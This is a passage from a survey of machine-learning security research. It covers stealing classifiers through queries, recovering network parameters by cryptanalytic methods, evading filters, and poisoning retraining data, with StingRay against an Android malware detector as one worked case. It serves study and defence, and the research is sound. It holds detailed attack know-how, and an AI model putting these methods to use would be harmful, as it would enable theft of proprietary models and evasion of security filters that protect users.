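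The substitute and the target model can differ a good deal. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, describe evasive inputs that carry over between models with different architectures and training data. A more accurate substitute doesn't necessarily produce inputs that transfer better. In the traffic-sign test, inputs made on a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as those made on two substitutes with 71.42%.

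The size of the alteration matters much more. For one substitute, raising ε from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the transfer rate from 22.35% to 85.22%. Oliynyk and colleagues used DeepFool, a method that makes very small changes to an image, and only 0% to 16% of the altered images fooled the target. They suspect the changes were too small. The substitute's and target's boundaries don't coincide, so an image that has barely crossed the first may not have crossed the second. The high rates from 2016 therefore apply to fairly large alterations, although people could still read the digits.

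An attacker can use a substitute's gradients even if a defender removes the target's. Papernot and colleagues trained a target to resist digits altered by shifts of 0.15, then attacked it with shifts of 0.3. Inputs computed from the target's own gradients fooled it 10.12% of the time, while those computed from a substitute's fooled it 38.54% of the time. Training the target against shifts of 0.3 reduced the second figure to 1.31%.

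### Unrelated photographs

A usable copy requires more varied inputs than a hundred digits. In *Knockoff Nets* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz queried four target models with photographs unrelated to the targets' tasks. The photographs came from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. The researchers sent each target 60,000 queries and trained a copy on the target's confidence scores.

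| Target's task | Target's accuracy | Copy, random photographs | Copy, chosen photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 68.0% | 69.7% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 47.7% | 44.6% |

Only 1% of the bird species matched an ImageNet category, so the attacker had no pictures of most of the birds that the copy learned to identify. The copy could still learn them because the scores show how strongly each irrelevant photograph resembles each of the 200 species, whereas a hard label would assign it to only one.

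For the last column, the attacker learned which categories to draw from. It became more likely to choose a category if the target gave confident answers to its photographs, if those answers covered many classes, or if the substitute still disagreed with them. This helped on three of the four tasks. The eye-disease model gave confident answers to every image, so its confidence didn't show which photographs were relevant. When the pool also contained the target's own training images, choosing categories this way let the copy of the bird classifier reach 68.3% accuracy with 10,000 queries instead of 60,000. Orekondy and colleagues also made a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for about $30.

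These results depend on two advantages that *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) points out in re-examining the attack. The attacker receives the complete list of scores and starts from a public network already trained on ImageNet. Without the scores, the attack is much weaker. Oliynyk and colleagues list the paper's results for a target trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The target's accuracy was 94.6%. After 100,000 queries with unrelated images, the copy reached 88.2% with scores but only 53.6% with hard labels.

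The photographs also have to be varied. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with an accuracy of 95.5%. When the queries were photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection from the same source, the copy reached 93.5%. With pictures of house numbers it reached at most 66.6%, and with handwritten digits 37.2%. A classifier of house numbers was easier to copy. Even queries of pure noise, the kind of input that had failed for Papernot and colleagues, produced a copy with an accuracy of over 84%.

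Knockoff Nets remains a standard attack. *CREDIT* (2026), which proposes a way to prove ownership of a copied model, uses that attack's random version as one of its two representative attacks. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that copying recovers meaningful parts of the target's behaviour even when the query data differ substantially from the target's own data.

### Inputs made by a generator

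Suitable photographs may not exist for a model trained on rare or private data, and such models are often the most valuable. Truong and colleagues therefore had the attacker make the inputs with a second neural network, the generator, which turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The attacker trains the generator and the substitute against each other:

min_S max_G E_z [ L( V(G(z)), S(G(z)) ) ].

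V is the target, S is the substitute, L measures how much their answers differ, and E_z is the average over random lists z. The attacker first adjusts the generator so that its images make L larger, then trains the substitute on new images to make L smaller. The images don't have to look like anything recognizable. Once the substitute has corrected one kind of error, the generator increases L more by producing images that expose another.

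Adjusting the generator requires knowing how L would change if each pixel changed. The attacker can calculate the substitute's part of this but not the target's, whose parameters are hidden. The solution is to estimate it with extra queries. The attacker sends an image x, then the same image shifted by a small step ε in a random direction u, and calculates

gradient ≈ d · [L(x + εu) − L(x)] / ε · u,

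where d is the number of values in the image. If the disagreement grew, the estimate points along u, and if it shrank, the estimate points the opposite way. A single random direction gives a very rough estimate, but one that still points uphill. Averaging over ten directions is more precise and uses more queries. To reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the attack needed about 10 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten. When the researchers deliberately reversed the estimate half the time, accuracy never rose above 20%.

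The choice of L also affected the copy's accuracy. Truong and colleagues added up the absolute differences between the two networks' logits, the raw class values that a network converts into probabilities. The target returned only probabilities, but the attacker could recover the logits almost exactly by taking logarithms and subtracting their mean, since the logits of these networks average close to zero. The logit differences produced a copy with 88.1% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for a more common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gradients of that divergence shrink as the substitute approaches the target, which leaves the generator with little information to learn from.

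The copy needed 20 million queries to reach 88.1% accuracy, compared with the target's 95.5%. Twenty million queries is 400 for every image in the CIFAR-10 training set, and they would have cost $10,000 at Google's minimum price for predictions in 2016. Another 10 million raised the copy's accuracy to 89.9%. The house-number classifier was easier to copy, and 2 million queries produced a copy with 95.2% accuracy, one point below the target. These counts exclude the trial runs needed to tune the attack.

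Later researchers removed the need to estimate gradients by giving the generator a different objective. According to *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023), the best method at the time also worked with hard labels, but it relied on a prepared set of images of random shapes on coloured backgrounds, so it was not strictly free of data.

### What makes a copy better

By 2025 there were dozens of attacks and several conflicting views about what mattered most. Oliynyk and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only labels and made 180 copies of each. They varied the copies' architecture, the source of the images, the number of queries (from 1,000 to 45,000) and how the queries were chosen.

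They concluded that the quality of a copy depends on whether the substitute's architecture suits the attacker's data, and that earlier work had overstated the importance of matching the target's architecture. With 1,000 real images, an 18-layer network usually made a better copy than a 34-layer one, even when the target itself had 34 layers. With 45,000 images, the larger network did best.

Researchers had paid too little attention to pretraining. A small substitute trained from scratch on generated images agreed with its target on 68.34% of test images when the target was also trained from scratch. Agreement was only 51.01% when a target of the same design had been pretrained on ImageNet. An attacker therefore does better to train the substitute the same way as the target.

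The source of the images made a large difference too. The following figures are the fidelity of 18-layer copies of the 34-layer target trained from scratch:

| Source of the images | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, the target's own data | 82.50% | 91.01% | 93.40% |
| CINIC-10, harder photographs of the same ten classes | 71.49% | 84.69% | 89.64% |
| Images from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator | 66.32% | 73.40% | 77.28% |

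An attacker who has only generated images may not notice the problem. On held-out images from the same generator, the last copy in the table agreed with the target 92.94% of the time, far above the true 77.28%. Attackers with the harder photographs underestimated their copies, measuring 77.88% agreement when the true figure was 89.64%.

Copying a network can also take far fewer queries than earlier attacks used. With 10,000 generated images, selected by active learning, Oliynyk and colleagues made a copy with 78.51% accuracy and 78.55% fidelity. Earlier attacks that used artificial images and hard labels took between 1.6 million and 20 million queries. Only two of those attacks made more accurate copies, at 84.51% and 87.93%, and each needed 8 million queries. The newer attack needs fewer partly because it draws on outside knowledge. Stable Diffusion, which generates the images, was trained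 on a huge number of real pictures, and the attacker has to know what the target classifies to request suitable ones. If the target was trained on rare medical scans, Stable Diffusion may not have been trained on similar images, and the attacker may not know what to request.

*T2S* (2026) likewise states that both collected and generated inputs can produce copies comparable to the target, given enough queries.

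### Accurate copies that make different mistakes

Jagielski and colleagues reduced the number of queries further by also training on images that they never sent to the target. Their attacker had all the target's CIFAR-10 training images but none of the labels. With 250 queries and ordinary training, the copy reached 53.35% accuracy. MixMatch, a method that also learns from the unlabelled images, raised this to 87.98% with the same number of queries and to 93.29% with 4,000. The target's own accuracy was 95.75%. Fidelity rose along with accuracy, to 93.99%. The unlabelled images contain no information about this particular target, but they help the copy get the right answer, which the target usually gives too.

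That route to fidelity works poorly on images the target gets wrong. Oliynyk and colleagues' 34-layer target, trained from scratch, was right on 93.61% of the test images. One copy, trained on the target's answers to 45,000 of the original images, was more accurate, at 96.67%, probably because it started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Yet its fidelity was only 93.50%, because it agreed with 98.44% of the target's correct answers but reproduced just 21.13% of its mistakes. For the other two targets, the best-matched copies reproduced 43.57% and 51.40% of the mistakes. An attacker who used one of these copies to look for the target's mistakes would miss about half of them or more.

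Oliynyk and colleagues found a clear tendency for more accurate models to be easier to copy faithfully. They infer that a target's accuracy limits the fidelity of its copies, but the limit isn't strict. Their weakest target was right on 91.76% of the images, and one copy agreed with it on 91.95%. Jagielski and colleagues had also slightly exceeded the supposed limit on house numbers, with a fidelity of 97.61% for a target that was 97.36% accurate.

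Mistakes are hard to copy partly because they depend on chance. Training begins with random parameters and processes the examples in random order. Jagielski and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on the same small pictures of clothing and compared their answers. The networks agreed on as few as 92% of the test images. Even with the same starting parameters and the same order of examples, agreement peaked at about 95%, because graphics processors do not always perform calculations in the same order. Since the target also comes from one such run, the researchers argue that even an attacker with its exact training set could not exceed 92% fidelity on this task by learning alone. The figure varies by task, and the best CIFAR-10 copy in the 2025 study reached 96.84%.

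*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) treats a stolen copy as one of many models that perform about equally well but can differ on individual inputs. It generates thousands of variants of each copy by randomly switching off a small share of the copy's units.

No general formula gives how close a copy can get with a given number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that, for networks with random parameters, a broad class of learning methods needs exponentially more examples as the number of layers grows. The parameters of trained networks are not random, and the experiments show that many of these networks are far easier to imitate. Zhao and colleagues list the limits of extraction under different constraints as an unsolved problem.

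## Can a network's exact parameters be recovered?

A substitute trained on a target's answers reproduces only some of the target's mistakes, partly because training involves randomness. An attacker who could calculate the target's parameters would avoid this problem, since a network with the same parameters makes the same mistakes. Researchers can now calculate the parameters of small ReLU networks by finding the inputs at which the network's output, or its decision boundary, bends.

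### What a bend reveals

A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its graph is flat until the total reaches zero, then rises in a straight line. A network combines many such units, so its output has many bends. These bends occur only where some unit switches on or off, and they divide the input space into regions. Each region has its own linear formula for the output.

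Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and a single unit:

f(a, b) = 3 · max(0, 2a − b − 1) + 4.

The attacker sees the exact output but doesn't know the five numbers in the formula. With b = 0, the output is 4 at a = 0 and at a = 0.25, then 5.5 at a = 0.75 and 7 at a = 1. The first two points lie on a flat line and the last two on a line with slope 6. These lines meet at a = 0.5, so the output bends there.

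The attacker then measures the slopes on both sides of the bend. At a = 0.4, small changes to a or b leave the output at 4, so both slopes are 0. At a = 0.6, the output rises by 6 per unit of a and falls by 3 per unit of b. The slopes therefore change by 6 and −3 across the bend, so the weights of a and b are in the ratio 2 to −1. If the weights are taken as 2 and −1, the bias on the same scale is −1, because the unit's total is zero at the bend and 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0 + bias = 0.

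The scale remains unknown, since 1 · max(0, 6a − 3b − 3) + 4 would give the same answers, but the attacker doesn't need it.

The sign does matter. The expression −2a + b + 1 is zero along the same line as 2a − b − 1, and for any total s

max(0, s) = s + max(0, −s).

Reversing the sign of a unit's weights therefore leaves the bend unchanged and changes the function only by a linear term. In the one-unit network, the attacker can tell that the unit is off at a = 0.4 because the output is flat there, but in a larger network, other units usually keep the output sloping on both sides of the bend.

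### Layer by layer

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) applied this idea to networks with up to three hidden layers, the layers between input and output. The attacker searches for bends along random lines and uses them to recover the first layer. The attacker can then calculate the first layer's output for any input and attack the second layer in the same way.

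The method resembles attacks on block ciphers, which, like neural networks, alternate secret linear steps with public nonlinear ones. Carlini and his co-authors argue that it would be surprising if networks resisted such attacks. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand an attacker who chooses the inputs, and network designers aim for accuracy instead.

Deeper layers are harder to recover. At each bend, about half of the units in the previous layer are off, so the attacker learns nothing there about the weights attached to them. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to collect several bends from the same unit, recover a different subset of its weights from each, and put the subsets on a common scale. Errors also grow from layer to layer. In the 2020 work, an error of about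 one millionth in the first layer became one ten-thousandth in the second, which could ruin the recovery of the third, so the researchers added a step that refines each layer before the attack moves to the next.

One attack extracted a digit classifier with 128 hidden units and 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output differed from the target's by at most about 0.00000003 on any permitted input. But in most deeper layers, the attacker could find the sign of each unit's weights only by trying every combination of signs. Each additional unit doubles the number of combinations, so a layer of 256 units has 2^256 of them.

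Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found a way to determine the signs one at a time. The attacker starts at a bend and makes a small change to the input that affects the target unit as strongly as possible. Suppose this changes the target unit's total by ε and the total of every other unit in its layer by about ε/√d, where d is the number of units in the layer. If the target unit is on, the overall size of the change is

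√(ε² + (d − 1) · ε²/d) ≈ 1.4ε.

If the unit is off, the ReLU blocks its contribution, and the output changes by only about ε. The attacker moves in both directions from the bend and notes which direction changes the output more. Other units can mask the difference, so the attacker repeats the test at about 200 bends.

This technique and two related ones found all 2,048 signs in a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million weights, taking 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The experiment covered only the signs, and the weights up to sign would come from the 2020 method. In theory, the number of queries and the computing time now grow only polynomially with the number of units.

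### Extraction from labels alone

These attacks need very precise numerical outputs, and their designers regarded returning only hard labels as a defence. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) showed that labels are enough in principle. An attacker can find points on the decision boundary by bisection. Within each linear region the boundary is flat, and its orientation gives the ratios of the network's slopes there.

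The attacker cannot tell which units are on at each point, so they have to try combinations of points until they find a consistent network. With n units in k hidden layers, the computation grows roughly as n · 2^(n² + n + k). For a single hidden layer, that is about 8 million steps with four units and more than 2^114 with ten. The tests therefore used networks with at most four hidden units and only two classes. One of them still had 100,489 parameters because it had 25,120 inputs, and extracting it took about 107 million queries.

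Bends in the boundary make the search much more efficient. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024), the attacker follows a flat piece of the boundary until its direction changes, which happens where a unit switches. The two flat pieces meet along an edge, and the unit's total is zero everywhere on that edge. For a first-layer unit in a network with three inputs, the edge is a line in the plane where the unit's total is zero. Two different edges from the same unit therefore determine the plane, and the plane's direction gives the unit's weights up to scale and sign.

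To find the sign, the attacker moves along the boundary in both directions from the bend. On the side where the unit is on, more of the change reaches later layers, so a unit in one of those layers tends to switch sooner. The attacker repeats this at many bends and takes a majority vote. If each vote is right only 55% of the time, the attacker needs about 1,000 votes to be 99% confident.

Carlini and his co-authors tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden units in four layers and 935,370 parameters. They recovered the weights up to sign, usually to at least 18 binary digits, in about 16 hours on a 256-core machine. However, they used two shortcuts that are not open to an outside attacker. They calculated slopes from the network's own parameters and assumed that each earlier layer had been perfectly extracted. They also left out the time needed to match bends that came from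 the same unit, which they expected to be weeks.

That estimate was probably far too low. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) timed the sorting on a small sample and calculated that sorting 100,000 bends would take about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, for the first layer alone. Their own method calculates an approximate weight vector from each bend and groups nearly parallel vectors. It recovered the first layer of a network of the same design in 6.36 hours, although they too used the network's parameters to find the bends.

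### Is the cost really polynomial?

The polynomial bound assumes that an attacker can find bends for every unit without an enormous number of queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute this for deep networks in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* They trained 20-layer networks with 256 units per hidden layer on pictures of digits and clothing, then fed them random noise. The lowest probability of any unit in a layer switching off fell exponentially with depth, as did the lowest probability of any unit switching on.

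If a unit is on with probability p, the attacker finds its bends at a rate roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), the chance that the unit is on for one of two random inputs and off for the other. For a unit that is off for one input in a million, that chance is about two in a million.

An attacker can ignore units that are always off, because they contribute nothing to the output. A unit that is always on passes its total to the next layer, so an attacker who omits it will get that layer wrong. When Ito and his co-authors left out one such unit in the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth, collecting more bends reduced the error at first, but the improvement levelled off. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker cannot choose the target's width.

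They also propose a remedy, cross-layer extraction. A ReLU leaves positive totals unchanged, so a unit that is always on is just another linear step, and its weights merge with those of the units it feeds. The attacker can work out the combined effect from bends in the next layer. The copy then matches the target unless one of these units switches off, which is extremely rare on random inputs.

The objection is right about growth, but how much it matters in practice depends on the network's depth. Canales-Martínez and colleagues never encountered an always-on unit in their trained networks, which were much shallower than 20 layers. Ito's team measured the probabilities on Gaussian noise, and better-chosen inputs might make some of these units switch more often.

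### A complete extraction from labels

The shortcuts in the 2024 experiment left open whether anyone could extract a trained deep network using only labels. Carlini and his co-authors later added a complete demonstration to their paper, but on an artificial network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. Ito, Miura and Todo point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) that this network was never trained. Its designers set the weight vectors in each hidden layer at right angles to one another and adjusted the biases so that each unit was on for about half the inputs, which makes the signs much easier to find.

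Ito's team replaced the walk along the boundary with a calculation that needs no further queries. At each bend, the attacker already knows the boundary's direction on both sides. The target unit's weights contribute to that direction only on the side where the unit is on. Across many bends, the alignment between the boundary's direction and the unit's weight vector therefore varies more on that side. In a test on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 units, the calculation got 506 of 510 signs right using 50 bends per unit. The walking method got 337 right from the same bends, though it was designed to use more.

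The researchers then extracted four trained networks, each with 784 inputs and 16 units per hidden layer, from hard labels alone. They compared each copy with its target on 100,000 Gaussian noise inputs.

| Training images | Hidden layers | Queries | Same label as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
| Digits | 6 | 106 billion | 99.95% |
| Clothing | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
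| Clothing | 6 | 106 billion | 99.74% |

The attack recovered every unit except those that were on for at most 1% of random inputs. These figures do not measure how often the copies would agree with their targets on actual pictures of digits or clothes.

Almost all the queries went into collecting bends. The networks with four hidden layers have about 13,500 parameters, so the attack used roughly 390,000 queries per parameter. The 2020 attack, which had access to full outputs, used about 30 per parameter on its digit classifier. At Google's minimum price in 2016, 5.3 billion queries would cost about $2.7 million and 106 billion about $53 million. An attacker who only wants a useful copy can spend far less by training a substitute.

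### Convolutional networks and unknown architectures

Image classifiers are usually convolutional networks, which use small shared filters called kernels. Many also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. Max pooling adds bends, because the output's slope can change where two values in a window tie for the largest.

Chen and colleagues carried out the first hard-label attack on networks of this kind in 2026. They used the shared kernel to their advantage. In a fully connected layer, the attacker must find several bends from the same unit, but in a convolutional layer, bends at different positions all provide information about the same weights. The team recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small classic network for reading characters, with about 2.1 billion queries in 12.65 hours. An earlier attack that used full outputs needed about 164 million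 queries for the same layers.

All these attacks assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that for convolutional layers the attacker can infer it from the weight vectors recovered at the bends. A convolutional unit has nonzero weights only for the patch of the picture it covers, whereas a unit in a fully connected layer usually has a nonzero weight for every input. If the nonzero weights form a 5-by-5 square, so does the kernel, and if neighbouring squares are offset by one pixel, the kernel moves one pixel at a time. The layer has as many kernels as there are different sets of weights. Bends caused by ties reveal the size and spacing of the pooling windows, because each gives the difference between two shifted copies of a kernel.

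The method works with either full outputs or hard labels and adds only a few queries to the extraction. It exactly recovered the architecture of every network tested. For fully connected networks, Liu and colleagues consider the problem already solved, because the only unknowns are the number and sizes of the layers.

### What separates these networks from deployed ones

The target networks were small and often inaccurate. The CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters was right on only 52% of the test images, while Carlini and colleagues cite a much larger network that reaches 99.5%. Canales-Martínez and colleagues exclude networks with skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers. Their method also requires activation functions with sharp bends, which smooth functions such as the sigmoid lack. Liu and colleagues mention later work that extends extraction to some other activation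 functions.

The attacks also assume that the target calculates with high precision, typically using 64-bit numbers. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expect that much deeper networks may require even higher precision. Rounding the scores would hide the tiny differences that the full-output attacks measure, but would not affect an attack that uses only labels.

Hard-label attacks depend instead on very fine control over the inputs. In 2024 experiments, Chen and colleagues located points on the boundary to within 10⁻¹². An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest change is about 0.004. The attacks also use values outside the range an image file can store. In the 2024 sign tests on the CIFAR-10 classifier, the inputs came from random points with values between −5 and 5, although the network had been trained on values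 between 0 and 1. A service that accepts only standard image files would reject such inputs or round them to the nearest permitted value.

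## How does probing yield new data that pass as legitimate?

An attacker with a perfect copy of a filter knows every input it accepts, but not which of them resemble real legitimate data. Classifiers generalise beyond their training examples, so the accepted region is usually larger than the region real data occupy. Any sample in the accepted region gets past the current filter. If the sample also resembles legitimate data, retraining the filter may not stop it.

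Finding accepted samples is the easier task, whether the attacker uses a substitute or the Anchor Points attack. The substitute can be crude, because an attacker can make up for a rough approximation of the boundary by sending more samples (Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu, 2017, *'Security Theater'*).

Outside knowledge can bring the samples closer to real data. Sethi and Kantardzic give the example of a website that distinguishes people from bots by the speed of mouse movements and the timing of clicks. An attacker who guesses that timing matters can look up typical human reaction times, try values from that range, and program the bot with the ones the site accepts.

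Sethi and colleagues use a filter with two yes/no features to show why resemblance matters. Its training data contain one legitimate sample, (1,1), which has both features, and one malicious sample, (0,0), which has neither. The filter accepts any input with at least one feature, so it accepts (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Only (1,1) matches the legitimate data, so an attacker who picks one of the three at random has a one in three chance of matching it.

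If the attacker picks (1,0), the owner can retrain the filter to require feature 2, which blocks the attack and still admits the legitimate sample. Requiring feature 1 does the same for (0,1). If the attacker picks (1,1), no rule based on these two features can separate the attack from the legitimate sample, because both have the same feature values.

### When retraining cannot separate the classes

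The attack with (1,1) is data nullification, in which a model retrained on the same features cannot separate attacks from legitimate data. Sethi and colleagues credit the term to *Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013).

Suppose that 900 legitimate messages and 100 attack messages all have the features (1,1). A filter that sees only these features must give all 1,000 the same answer. If it accepts them, 100 attacks get through, and if it rejects them, it blocks 900 legitimate messages. More training data would not change this. The lowest error rate that any rule can reach is

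E_min = Σₓ min( P(x, legitimate), P(x, malicious) ),

where the sum runs over all combinations of features x, and P is the share of all messages that have those features and belong to that class. If the 1,000 messages are the whole traffic, the minimum error is 10%. Had the attacker used (1,0) instead, it would be zero, because no legitimate message has that combination. With numerical features, exact matches are rare, so nullification becomes a matter of how much the two classes overlap.

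To recover, the owner has to find a new feature that distinguishes the attacks and collect training data that include it, a process Sethi and colleagues describe as slow and expensive. The owner may also take longer to notice the attack, because a monitor that looks for unusual inputs will find few. A blacklist can still block individual messages or files, because two items with the same features need not be identical, but it won't stop new ones.

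### How much an accepted sample gives away

The filter's design affects how likely an accepted sample is to match the legitimate data. Sethi and colleagues compare several designs for data with N yes/no features, where the one legitimate sample has all the features and the one malicious sample has none. With N = 10, there are 1,024 possible inputs. The attacker tries them at random, looking for any that the filter accepts.

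| The filter accepts an input if it has | Inputs accepted, out of 1,024 | Chance that an accepted input matches the legitimate sample | Features to add to the malicious sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| one particular feature | 512 | 1 in 512 | 1 |
| any of the ten features | 1,023 | 1 in 1,023 | 1 |
| a majority of the features | 386 | 1 in 386 | 6 |
| all ten features | 1 | certain | 10 |

Random guesses evade the one-feature rule half the time, but a successful guess reveals little about the legitimate data. Only one guess in 1,024 evades the rule that requires all ten features, but that guess reveals the legitimate sample exactly.

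The figures for the majority rule differ from those in the paper, which puts the chance of evasion at one half. That is correct only for an odd number of features. A strict majority of ten is at least six, and the number of inputs with six or more features is

210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 386,

or about 38% of the total. Another 252 inputs have exactly five features, which is a tie.

Sethi and colleagues warn that a restrictive filter leads an attacker straight to the legitimate data. This is only partly true for an attacker who just guesses, because a single guess has the same 1-in-1,024 chance of hitting the legitimate sample under every rule in the table. The attacker does know when a guess has hit the sample under the strictest rule, and can then reuse it. Under the one-feature rule, the attacker cannot tell the sample from the 511 other accepted inputs.

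A more methodical attacker can learn much more from the majority rule. Suppose the attacker has an accepted input with exactly six features. Removing any one of them gets the input rejected, so six probes show that all six count. The attacker then leaves one of them out and adds each of the other four features in turn. The filter accepts the input each time, so those four count too. After ten probes, the attacker can submit an input with all ten features, which in this example is the legitimate sample. Combining answers this way also helps an attacker get past monitors that compare several models.

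Real data are harder to imitate. A normal email does not contain every word that a spam filter treats as a sign of legitimacy, so a message that did would look odd. The attacker would also need to know which words normally occur together.

Probing would not reveal the other nine features under the one-feature rule, because they never affect the answer. Sethi and colleagues therefore propose leaving some informative features out of the deployed filter, so that the owner can use them when retraining. But the filter is easy to evade in the meantime, because a spammer who wants to send a particular message would have to change only one feature, compared with six under the majority rule. The best design therefore depends on whether the attacker cares what the accepted sample contains.

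### A tight boundary around the legitimate data

Sethi and colleagues tested this trade-off on numerical data using a one-class classifier, which learns only from legitimate samples and rejects anything outside a tight boundary around them. They compared it with a linear classifier trained on both classes and ran the Anchor Points attack against each. To measure what they call data leakage, they trained a separate one-class classifier on the legitimate data and recorded the share of attack samples it accepted.

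| Data | Filter | Attack samples that got past it | Data leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 2 features | One-class | 56% | 67% |
| Artificial, 2 features | Two-class | 89% | 0% |
| Artificial, 10 features | One-class | 4% | 67% |
| Artificial, 10 features | Two-class | 99% | 10% |
| Mouse movements, 26 features | One-class | 88% | 23% |
| Mouse movements, 26 features | Two-class | 99% | 1% |

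On average, the one-class filter lowered the evasion rate by 46 percentage points and raised the share of samples that landed among the legitimate training data by 49 points. Evasion fell by 95 points on the artificial data with ten features, but by only 11 on the mouse movements, the only real data set in the comparison. The researchers left out their other data sets because they could not train an accurate one-class classifier on them.

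The leakage figures are also hard to interpret. The classifier that measured leakage was apparently the same type as the one-class filter, with the same settings, so the two should have accepted roughly the same samples. Yet on the ten-feature data the filter accepted 4% and the measuring classifier 67%, and the paper does not explain the gap. The direction of the effect is less doubtful, since any sample inside a tight boundary around the legitimate data must be close to those data. Sethi and colleagues did not retrain a filter on the attack samples, so they measured only indirectly how difficult recovery might be.

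### How accepted samples shift the next model

Attackers cause some of the changes in data that make retraining necessary. These include changes that evade the current classifier and changes that make later evasion easier, according to Baqazi's summary of Kantchelian and colleagues' work in *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*.

The effect of an accepted attack sample on the next model depends largely on its label. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) defines τ as the share of adversarial malware samples that enter the training set labelled as benign. At τ = 0, all the labels are correct and the samples help the next model recognise such attacks, while at τ = 1 every sample trains it to accept them. If the current filter supplies the labels, τ is 1 for the attack samples that it accepted. Correct labels would not solve the problem after data nullification, because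 the features no longer separate the two classes.

Mislabelled samples can move a filter's decision boundary. Suppose a filter scores each message and accepts scores up to 6, halfway between the average legitimate score of 2 and the average malicious score of 10. The attacker sends messages that score exactly 6, and the owner adds them to the training data as legitimate. If they make up 10% of the data labelled legitimate, the average of that data rises to 2.4 and the threshold to 6.2. The attacker can then repeat the attack with messages that score 6.2, but the threshold levels off at about 6.21 because genuine messages still make up 90% of the data labelled legitimate. If the attacker's messages make up half of that data instead, the threshold rises to 7, then 7.25, and levels off at about 7.33.

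In this model, the attacker's share of the data matters more than the number of rounds. In *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, Bhargava aims to estimate how few poison samples an attacker would need to make a detector classify the real attack as benign.

The owner can also clean the data before retraining. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) finds that poison designed only to do the most damage looks quite different from genuine data, so outlier detection can remove it. An attacker can get samples past inspection by placing them in the middle of the legitimate data, but they then barely move the boundary. Placing them near the boundary moves it further but makes them easier to spot.

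*Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reviews poisoning methods designed to get past defences. One constrains the poison to resemble benign files, and others target a defence that discards 15% of the training points.

### Poison built on a substitute

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, developed an attack called StingRay that uses a substitute to prepare poison with correct labels. Its aim is to make the next model accept one particular malicious sample. In their main security example, the sample is a malicious Android app, and the attacker proceeds as follows:

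1. Train a substitute on whatever data and features are available.
2. Choose a benign app that resembles the malicious one.
3. Copy some of the malicious app's features, such as the permissions it requests, into the benign app.
4. Discard the result if adding it to the training data noticeably harms the substitute's performance.
5. Retrain the substitute with the remaining poison, and repeat from step 2 until it classifies the malicious app as benign.

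The altered apps are still benign, so the benign label is correct. Once enough benign apps in the training data share features with the malicious app, those features count as weaker evidence of malice in the model. Suciu and colleagues rebuilt Drebin, a published linear detector, using 123,453 apps. They limited each attack to 425 poison apps, or about 0.5% of the training set, and copied ten features into each app.

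The researchers also checked whether their poison would be labeled benign, as the attack required. The labels for Drebin's data had come from VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many antivirus products. They submitted 19,632 altered apps to VirusTotal, but set aside 7,785 because it had begun to flag apps that were benign in the original data. Of the remaining 11,847, VirusTotal passed 10,536 (89%) as benign.

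StingRay can also get past defences that clean the training data. One of these, Reject on Negative Impact, measures how much each suspicious training sample worsens the model and discards the most harmful ones. Each StingRay sample does little harm alone, and only the combination changes the model's answer for the chosen app. Suciu and colleagues report that the attack bypassed two existing defences and a third they adapted to detect targeted poisoning.

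StingRay comes close to linking probing to retraining, but the attacker trained the substitute model using partial knowledge of the target's data, features and algorithm, not the target's outputs.

Missing features can seriously hinder such an attacker. In a separate test of evasion on handwritten digits, Suciu and colleagues cropped 32% of the pixels from the attacker's images. The attacker's altered digits fooled the substitute 67% of the time but the target only 3% of the time.

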